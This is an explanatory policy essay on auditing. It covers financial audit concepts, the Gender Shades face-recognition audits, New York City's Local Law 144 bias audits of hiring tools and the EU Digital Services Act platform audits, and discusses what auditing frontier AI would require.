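# Extending Algorithmic Audits to Frontier AI, and the Audit Standards This Would Require

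## What an audit is, and how algorithmic auditing developed

In an audit, a qualified party systematically compares evidence about an organisation or a system with stated criteria and reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. Accountants have long audited company accounts. In the 2010s, researchers and journalists began to do something similar with software that ranks job applicants, analyses faces or selects advertisements. This became known as algorithmic auditing, which means examining an automated system's behaviour or effects, usually for bias, error or breach of a law in one defined use. Lawmakers and AI companies now want audits of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and of the companies that train them. How much of the older practice applies to frontier AI depends on what an audit consists of, and its parts are easiest to see in finance.

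### The parts of an audit

BerryDunn's *Independent Auditor's Report*, a sample from an American accounting firm, is about a fictional business called ABC Company. Suppose that ABC makes garden furniture, sold $100 million of it last year and now wants a bank loan. ABC is the audited party, and its managers draw up the accounts. The bank and the shareholders are the users of the auditor's report because they have money at stake and cannot go through the books themselves. Economists call this imbalance in knowledge information asymmetry. An audit helps to reduce it by providing an independent opinion, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2017), the US government's official journal.

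The auditor, an outside accounting firm, needs criteria to judge the accounts against. Here the criteria are generally accepted accounting principles, the American rules for how a company presents its accounts, including the year in which a sale counts. The auditor then gathers evidence, such as invoices, bank confirmations and shipping records. Suppose the auditor finds that ABC booked $3 million of sales in December for chairs that left the warehouse in January. This error is material if it is large or serious enough to change a reader's decision. If the auditor judged at the outset that a $1 million error could sway a lender, the $3 million error is material, but a $3,000 error of the same kind would not be.

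Because no auditor checks every chair, the conclusion carries a degree of confidence, which accountants call assurance. "Reasonable" assurance is high but not absolute, while "limited" assurance rests on less work and supports a weaker conclusion. If ABC corrects the December figure, the auditor can give the opinion that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position. *AS 3101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, prescribes the same wording. If ABC refuses, the auditor can issue a qualified opinion, which under the PCAOB's *AS 3105* means that the accounts are fair except for a stated matter. If the shipping records have vanished, the auditor may have to formally declare that there is too little evidence to give an opinion.

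ABC must follow accounting principles, while the auditor must follow a separate set of rules, called auditing standards, which cover planning, evidence, independence and reporting. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in finance, health, the environment and other fields, makes the same distinction in a footnote. Under an older PCAOB standard, the auditor may declare that accounts conform with accounting principles only after an audit that follows auditing standards.

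An audit can lack either rulebook. Without accounting principles, ABC's auditor could do flawless work and still have only a personal opinion on whether December was too early. If there were no auditing standard, the bank could not tell whether the auditor had looked at any shipping records. Even when criteria are written down, inspectors can apply them inconsistently. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. They also cite a randomised trial in which training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

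The vocabulary is looser in AI. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, found that people often use auditing, evaluation, impact assessment, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and assurance interchangeably. The most important distinction is between an evaluation, which is any measurement of what a model or system does, and an audit, which judges such measurements against criteria. For example, if a model answers 30 percent of a set of dangerous chemistry questions, that figure is an evaluation result. An auditor can't judge whether the model passes until someone has decided what percentage is too high. Bogen recommends that evaluators set this threshold before they run the test.

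### How outsiders began to test algorithms

Algorithmic auditing borrowed its method from social science. In a classic audit study of discrimination, researchers send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, and count the replies. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Balakrishnan, 2022) summarises a paper by Briana Vecchione, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy that draws lessons about algorithms from the history of such studies. The method appeals to researchers with no contacts inside a company because it needs only black-box access, where the auditor can send inputs and see outputs but nothing else.

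The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, a technology related to software that identifies people. The study first examined photo collections used as benchmarks for such products. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of another, so a product could fail on darker faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru then built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist gave each face its final label on a six-point scale of skin type. In April and May 2017 they used it to test products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

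The products' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9 to 93.7 percent, but their error rates were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8 and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women appeared in about a fifth of the portraits but accounted for at least 61 percent of the errors. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether image quality explained the gap. They repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where resolution was comparable to the European pictures and the faces covered a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern.

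The companies received the findings in December 2017, two months before the public. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the three products and added two more, from Amazon and Kairos, reporting the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Product | Error, lighter men, May 2017 | Error, darker women, May 2017 | Error, darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
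| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |

All three of the original targets had released new versions within seven months, and their overall error fell along with the disparity. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that public naming prompted the companies to improve, but does not prove it, because nobody had run the test on those two in 2017 and their own rate of progress is unknown. IBM's replication of the test gave an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. The rates differed because IBM counted only answers in which its software had more than 99 percent confidence, and no auditing standard existed to settle which count was right.

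The problem remained despite better scores on one benchmark. *Two-Face* (2021), a later audit of commercial face recognition, cites a series of follow-up studies in which disparities persisted after the first audit and results varied with the date of the test. The first audit's effect on official testing may have mattered more. According to Raji and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had run regular trials of face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and had missed very large ones.

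*Gender Shades* achieved all this without most of the formal parts of an audit. No one had set criteria, so the paper in effect supplied its own standard that error rates should not differ greatly between groups. Few readers needed an expert to tell them that the difference between error rates of 34.7 percent and 0.3 percent was material. Each photograph had one label to compare with the software's answer. The test was cheap, and other researchers could repeat it.

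### Internal, commissioned and adversarial audits

Audits are conventionally classified by the auditor's relationship to the audited party. A company performs a first-party audit on itself, a customer or other contractual partner performs a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body hired for the job performs a third-party audit. Outsiders such as Buolamwini and Gebru, whom nobody hired, do not strictly fit this scheme. Raji and colleagues warn against trusting the labels. If the company selects the auditor, pays the fee, and decides the scope and access, a nominal third-party audit may be hard to tell from a first-party one. For AI, it is more useful to classify audits as internal, commissioned or adversarial.

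A company's own staff carry out an internal audit. They have access to the code, the data and the colleagues who produced both, and they can get a fault fixed before release. But the company also employs them, so it can punish or silence their criticism. Raji and colleagues point to Google's dismissal of AI researchers who had criticised large language models, and to reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

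In a commissioned audit, the company hires an outsider, and two cases from the hiring industry show how much the contract terms matter. The vendor HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the result. Another vendor, pymetrics, gave its auditors far more access. As the auditors recount in *Algorithm Audits*, Professor Wilson and a team at Northeastern University examined in 2020 whether the company's source code correctly applied the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. (If half the men pass, at least 40 percent of the women should.) They also looked for ways to evade the company's bias tests with malicious inputs. Black-box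 access would not have let them read the code. But pymetrics had helped to frame the questions, and the contract restricted what the auditors could share.

An adversarial audit, such as *Gender Shades*, needs no consent from the company. The auditors choose the question and publish what they like, but they see only what a customer sees and sometimes face legal pressure. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Clearview AI, a face recognition company, subpoenaed civil-society critics. The most independent auditors therefore tend to have the least access. Financial auditors largely avoid this problem because they receive confidential records under rules that limit the client's hold over them. A third-party auditor in the full sense, an outsider with no stake in the result, would need similar access and protection to audit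 AI.

### Lessons from older audit systems

*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, examines what made audits work in other fields. Its firmest evidence is about who pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool of government-distributed funds than when the audited firm paid them. Car owners who may choose their own inspector choose lenient ones. Across nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned consulting fees from Enron and feared losing it as a client. The Enron scandal led Congress to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. For AI, *Outsider Oversight* recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central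 fund pay for the audit. Forced rotation of auditors has weaker support, because a new auditor is less attached to the client but also understands the business less well.

The survey found that every established audit system it covered, except AI auditing, gives auditors some access to confidential information, either by letting them enter the premises or by letting them inspect the books. It identifies this lack of access as the most serious weakness of AI auditing and does not accept trade secrecy as a justification. NIST, for example, tests face recognition software through a purpose-built interface that protects the vendors' models.

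An audit should ask a question specific enough to answer. "Does this advertising platform violate the Fair Housing Act?" gives an auditor more to work with than "Is there bias?" But a precise question can leave out other problems. Clearview AI advertised 100 percent accuracy across demographic groups under a civil-liberties organisation's test method. Even if true, the claim had no bearing on the lawsuits over how the company had obtained its photographs.

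Auditing standards involve a similar trade-off. When Belgium made its financial auditors' procedures more rule-based, they made fewer errors and became more independent, but other research found that very detailed rules encourage auditors to tick boxes without thinking. Raji and colleagues favour common standards, training and accreditation, but are less sure about state licensing, for which the evidence is mixed.

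They propose a public register of audit reports, at least in summary, so that companies cannot hide bad ones. Some secrecy can be useful. The PCAOB gives audit firms a reason to fix defects in their quality controls quickly by withholding the defects it finds if the firm repairs them within twelve months. Published grades can also mislead, as restaurant hygiene scores did in several American jurisdictions where grades became inflated.

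Almost none of this evidence comes from AI, and the survey is selective by its own account. The remedies may also work only in combination, according to the survey, since access to a company's records helps little if the auditor has a reason not to examine them.

### What is different about frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best performance at the time. Laws often define it by the amount of computing used for training instead. Under either definition, the audited party is the developer, the company that trains the model.

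A hiring tool has one job, so an auditor can ask a specific question, such as whether it passes women at a lower rate than men, and answer it from one kind of record. A single frontier model, by contrast, may draft contracts, write code and answer medical questions, and customers keep finding new tasks for it. Its abilities are also uncertain, because training can produce skills that nobody specified. Brundage and colleagues note that the most capable systems are, other things equal, the least well understood because they are new. An auditor must therefore check for known dangers and also search for ones nobody has identified.

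Meanwhile, developers keep changing the model and the software around it, and users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that findings should come with stated conditions and expire when those conditions no longer hold. Annual audits suit financial accounts, which close on a fixed date each year, but they are poorly suited to systems that change this quickly.

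The harms also differ in frequency and severity. About 270 portraits of darker-skinned women were enough to reveal an error rate of one in three. The most serious worries about frontier AI concern events, such as help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, that might arise in a tiny fraction of conversations and do enormous damage. A thousand test prompts could easily miss all of them, so a clean result would offer little reassurance.

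A frontier developer also has a stronger case for confidentiality than HireVue had. Like any vendor, it has trade secrets, but some details of its safeguards would also help an attacker defeat them, and anyone who stole the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, would have the model itself. Brundage and colleagues conclude that more public disclosure cannot replace an audit, since much of the relevant information should stay private and takes an expert to interpret. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models and stand to gain from demand for such work, but their reasoning is sound, and ABC's bank relies on the same reasoning.

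The last difference is in what auditors examine. A hiring tool harms no applicants until an employer uses it, but a frontier model can do damage before any customer sees it, through theft, misuse by staff, or its own unintended behaviour while the developer is using it internally. Testing the product on sale would not detect these risks, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security, its hardware and how it makes safety decisions. This makes the frontier audit more like the examination of ABC Company than like *Gender Shades*, although AI safety does not yet have standards as detailed or as generally accepted as accounting principles.

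### Six questions to ask of any audit regime

Audit regimes that look alike on paper can differ a great deal in what their conclusions are worth. Six questions bring the differences out.

1. What is the yardstick? The criteria may be a numerical limit, a legal duty or the company's own written policy, and a company that writes its own yardstick can pass by setting it low.
2. What may the auditor see? The answer may be only the model's outputs, or it may extend to its internal workings and to the documents and staff around it.
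3. Who is the auditor, and who pays? It matters too who can dismiss the auditor, and what else the auditor hopes to sell to the client.
4. How sure is the conclusion? An auditor who took the company's documents on trust can rule out less than one who checked them, and should state as much.
5. What does the public get to read? A full report, a summary and a one-line certificate support very different degrees of outside scrutiny, especially if the company edits the text first.
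6. What follows from a bad result? ABC might lose its loan. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ faced bad publicity and rivals who were already fixing the same fault. Where neither lenders, customers nor regulators act on an audit, the company can file it and carry on.

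## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require algorithmic audits of commercial software. Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021 and effective July 5, 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for race and sex bias within the past year. The city prescribes how to calculate bias, including which denominator to use, whereas the researchers who tested face recognition had to decide for themselves what to measure, and IBM could respond with a different count.

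### Who needs an audit, and what they must publish

The law requires employers and employment agencies to have their hiring tools audited for bias. Most employers lease these tools from software vendors, but the law places no obligation on the vendors, largely because a city has little authority over companies based elsewhere.

The law covers software that produces a simplified output about a candidate, such as a score or a ranking, and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool "substantially" assists or replaces judgement only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors is therefore exempt, even if a competitor using the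 same product is not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) studied the public comments on the draft rule and found that vendors lobbied for narrower definitions, while civil society groups warned that "substantially" would let employers exempt themselves.

An auditor is not independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or if during the audit it has an employment relationship with, or a financial interest in, the employer or vendor. The employer may still choose and pay the auditor, and the rule requires no licence or qualification.

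The employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and impact ratios, and the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, but need not offer them another way to apply. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The city keeps no central register of audits, so anyone comparing them must look for each one on the employer's website.

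### How the impact ratio works

A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The audit compares these rates:

**impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group**

If ABC Company uses software to screen 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the software advances 200 of the women and 250 of the men, the selection rates are 0.20 and 0.25. The women's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80. The men, as the most-selected group, have a ratio of 1.00. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

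The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A practice has adverse impact if it disproportionately screens out one group, whether or not the employer intended it to. ABC's ratio is exactly 0.8, and it would have been 0.796 if one fewer woman had been selected. Such a small change makes no substantive difference, so the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace civil rights law, calls the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb. An employer can lawfully use a practice with a ratio below 0.8 if it can justify the practice, and discrimination is still possible when the ratio is higher.

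Local Law 144 does not set a passing mark, such as the four-fifths rule. If ABC's ratio were 0.30, the company could publish it and keep using the software without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The city therefore requires an evaluation with a fixed formula, which is not strictly an audit because readers have to supply the criterion for judging the result.

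When a tool scores every candidate and leaves the employer to choose a cut-off, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The city's rule gives the example of a fictional employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Women's scoring rate is 0.82 times men's, which looks acceptable. But only 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. However, the sample includes just 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If one more had, the ratio would have been 0.44. The rule doesn't require auditors to report a margin of error.

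The median is also an odd place to measure, because few employers interview half of their applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the official ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 are men and 4 are women, the ratio at the actual cut-off is 0.04 ÷ 0.16 = 0.25.

### What the ratio leaves out

*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) explains that US civil rights law is concerned with whether a hiring test measures what the job requires. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, calls that question "evergreen", but the impact ratio doesn't help answer it. Choosing applicants by lottery would give every large group a ratio close to 1.00 without identifying who could do the work. The city's audit also omits age, disability and religion.

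Some applicants do not disclose their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83 percent of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. They calculated how much the missing data could change each group's selection rate by assuming, for each group in turn, that every unknown applicant belonged to it. If *s* of a group's *a* known applicants advanced, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*).

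Suppose that ABC had another 300 applicants of unknown sex. If all of them were women whom the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 200 ÷ 1,300, or about 0.15, and their impact ratio 0.62. If all were women whom it advanced, the women's rate would be 500 ÷ 1,300, or about 0.38. Women would then be the most-selected group, with a ratio of 1.00, and the men's ratio would be 0.65. The published 0.80 is compatible with either result and anything in between. On this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is extreme, 70 percent of the ratios they examined could really have been below 0.8. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

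An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This exemption exists because very small groups give erratic ratios, but it also means that some groups rarely appear in the reports. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted a fifth of all ratios under this exemption, mostly those for Indigenous people.

Pooling can conceal more than either of these gaps. An employer may rely on an audit that combines data from many employers and many kinds of job, provided that it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. With invented numbers, pooling can work like this:

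| Position | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.75 (white applicants) |
| Finance | 200 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.67 (Black applicants) |
| Both together | 600 of 2,000 | 600 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Each position fails the four-fifths rule, yet the pooled audit gives a perfect result. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found roughly this pattern in about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions, all screened by pymetrics, the vendor that had opened its source code to auditors in 2020. Although pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds, 10.62 percent of the positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants when assessed separately, and those positions received about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. According to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI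 hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, US employment law assesses adverse impact one position at a time, so a clean pooled result gives an employer little protection in court.

If an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16 percent of audit reports did so, and that some of the data had no evident connection with the tool. One data set gave every group the same selection rate. In another, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will give large groups an impact ratio near 1.00 regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

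### How auditors worked

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. The main obstacle was access to data. The employer needs the audit, but the vendor usually holds the data, and the law gives the vendor no reason to help. Some auditors were hindered by non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their clients, while others received only a controlled feed of selected data. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get enough data for a proper audit.

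The city gave little guidance on which data to use. The same auditor said anyone acting in bad faith could easily "pick rows that would give stellar results". Another reported that a client with no records of sex had assumed half of its applicants were men. Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that applicants' race or sex was still being guessed from their names, although the rules prohibit it.

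The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some only did the calculations and wrote the report, while others also advised clients on how to reduce bias. Two declined to call themselves auditors because they sold audit preparation, which they thought incompatible with independence. Two participants pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients, a restriction aimed at arrangements like Arthur Andersen's with Enron, which it both audited and advised. In some early cases, employers had conducted the audit in-house, reasoning that another department counted as independent.

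Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, trace such problems to the rules, which largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In financial auditing terms, the city specified one figure that the accounts must contain but set almost no auditing standard. As a result, auditors have interpreted even the comparison group for that figure, the impact ratio, differently. The ratio should not exceed 1.00, because its denominator is meant to be the highest rate, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1.00 in 54 percent of audits.

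### Whether employers complied

To find out how many employers had published an audit, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each website of 391 employers, drawn largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates. The researchers then checked the findings and wrote to the employers to catch anything the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

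Outsiders can't tell whether the other 95 percent broke the law. An employer without a report may use no automated tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

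Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were suppressing bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so, because a low ratio is evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fines.

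Results looked worse in the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled a year later, where 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios. One report can contain dozens, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across many audits. Gerchick and colleagues also found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. They found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year that the tool stays in use.

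The city did little to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that in a review of 32 companies the city department found one problem and the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. Because the law depends on disclosure, it most needs inspectors when employers neither disclose their use of AI nor post an audit. The department struggled most in those cases, according to the Comptroller's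 newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

Enforcement may now become more serious. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits when employers expect inspections. The law firm WilmerHale reported in November that the department had a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions were among its early priorities (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026). The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

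The consequences of a low ratio are harder to predict because the city left them to job seekers, bad publicity and discrimination law. Job seekers could rarely find the reports, and Burrows describes how the Trump administration is attacking disparate impact, the legal doctrine that cases based on unequal selection rates depend on. Private lawsuits remain possible. Dunham reports that in a case against Workday, a large vendor of hiring software, a federal judge has ruled that the vendor can be treated as an employer under federal discrimination law. Such lawsuits could eventually reach the companies that Local Law 144 does not regulate.

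### Audit-washing, and the case for a narrow number

Critics charge that audits like these give products unearned approval, a practice known as audit-washing. Buyers may stop asking questions about a product once they see that it has been audited. Before the law took effect, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) warned in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that claims of passing an audit are hard to verify without common standards and could make bias and harm worse.

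Gerchick and colleagues found several claims about New York audits that have no basis in the law, which does not define a pass. One audit relied entirely on test data and showed its results on a dashboard with only green lights. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but its public report did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of candidates, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone.

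A narrow measure is still useful if people treat it as narrow. The city requires employers to publish the counts behind each ratio, so readers can recalculate the ratios, which they could not do with a general assurance that a tool is fair. Gerchick and colleagues did this and found selection rates that did not match the counts in the same table. They could calculate the effect of missing data only because the rule requires employers to disclose how many applicants have unknown demographics.

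Having to measure bias can also change how a company behaves. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had begun to document their systems and discuss bias for the first time, and at least one employer withdrew its tools from New York. But an employer that stops using an algorithm may go back to recruiters who are more biased, and nobody has shown that the law reduced discrimination. One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which comes out badly but has to be made before the others. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body involved in the interviews, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer.

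The critics are right about the green lights and the word "passed", but their evidence does not show that the city should have done without a number. Many of the defects lie outside the formula. The audited party decides whether the law applies, supplies or selects much of the data, and controls the only public copy of the result. The city could change all three and keep the ratio. The pymetrics data suggest that it should also require separate results for each position. However, no change to the ratio would show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. That requires other evidence, such as later job performance.

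### Why frontier AI has no equivalent ratio

A fixed metric makes audits cheap, lets outsiders compare products, and prevents the auditor from choosing a flattering test after seeing the results. The impact ratio can do this for hiring tools when the data are sound, because each applicant either advances or does not, and hiring produces thousands of these recorded outcomes. The most-selected group also provides a ready-made baseline.

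The most serious risks of frontier AI have none of these features. One is that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. An auditor could count dangerous answers per million conversations, but most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, and the result would depend on who was asking. Counting only attempts by determined experts would give a different figure, and the auditor would have to guess how many such people exist. There is also no comparison group. An impact ratio would not measure the absolute amount of harm, which is what matters, since a model that gave men and women equal help with a weapon would score 1.00.

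There is also no settled measure that combines the danger in a model's answers with other risks, such as the theft of its weights. Lawmakers who want audits anyway can impose a broad duty on companies to assess and reduce risk, as the European Union has done for large online platforms, and let auditors judge whether a company has done enough.

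## The European Union's audits of large online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check dozens of duties, which range from narrow ones, such as publishing the terms of service in every official EU language, to very broad ones. Article 34 requires a company to identify and assess the "systemic risks" of its service, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Among audit regimes with published results, this is the closest to an audit of frontier AI, because auditors have to judge how a company handles open-ended risks with no established formula for assessing them.

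The audits apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these services and can fine them.

### From choosing an auditor to the follow-up report

Article 37 of the DSA sets the basic terms of the audit, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules for carrying it out. The company chooses the auditor and must first check that the firm is competent and independent. The auditor may not sell the company related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit. It also may not do these audits for the same company for more than ten years or accept a fee that depends on the result. Disqualifying services include advice on internal controls and private tests of content moderation, but a firm that audits the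 company's financial accounts remains eligible. These rules address the kind of conflict Arthur Andersen had at Enron, but they do less about an auditor's interest in being rehired the next year.

Auditors have much wider access than in New York. Before the audit starts, the company must give the auditor descriptions of its internal controls, any risk analysis it has done and an explanation of its algorithms. It must then provide all the data needed for the audit, including personal data, and access to staff, premises, computer systems, test environments and subcontractors. In practice, companies can still resist. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), the first audit of the social network X, records that FTI collected less evidence in some areas because X regarded the information as commercially or legally privileged.

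The company also gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. Suppose a video platform aims to review 90 percent of child-safety reports within 24 hours and manages 92 percent. An auditor who thinks 24 hours is far too slow can criticise the target. But according to the European Commission's explanatory notes, if a company meets its own benchmarks and the auditor has remarks on them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments", which is a pass.

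Other parts of the same regulation support the opposite reading. For Articles 34 and 35, the auditor must judge whether the company identified its risks appropriately and whether its countermeasures work, partly by comparing how it handled each risk before and after introducing them. An auditor who considers the 24-hour target dangerous therefore has grounds to fail the platform. The regulation gives auditors considerable freedom to choose between the two readings.

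Next, the auditor estimates the audit risk, which is the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion. The regulation divides it into three parts, taken from financial auditing, where textbooks multiply them:

**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Inherent risk is the chance that a breach arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. With invented figures of 50, 40 and 25 percent, the audit risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 percent. If the company's checks catch nothing, control risk rises to 100 percent, and the auditor must test enough to cut detection risk to 10 percent to keep the audit risk at 5 percent. The regulation does not require numbers, and it is hard to see where an auditor would get them for a risk such as harm to an election. The auditor must also set a materiality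 threshold, in figures or in words, before starting work.

The auditor then tests the company's controls, analyses its records and, where there are reasonable doubts, tests the algorithms directly. The regulation suggests using simulated environments, automated collection of data from the live service, and adversarial tests. It also mentions chat functions built on large language models, for which the auditor should first examine the company's controls and then choose tests based on how robust those controls are.

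For each duty, the auditor must reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" with reasonable assurance. The rules do not allow limited assurance instead, so an auditor with too little evidence must explain why it could not reach a conclusion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. FTI wrote its own definition of reasonable assurance, "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate given the likely benefits. It said there was no other relevant definition, although the regulation contains one.

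When the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends specific measures. The company then has a month to produce an audit implementation report, in which it adopts each recommendation or justifies refusing it. Publication follows three months after the audit, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and the company may remove confidential information from the public version.

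### What the published audits found

Companies published the first round of reports in late 2024 and the second a year later. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. For the other two, X hired FTI and Wikipedia hired a smaller firm, Holistic AI. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam. Tech Policy Press, a news site, noted that many of the accounting firms had existing relationships with the platforms.

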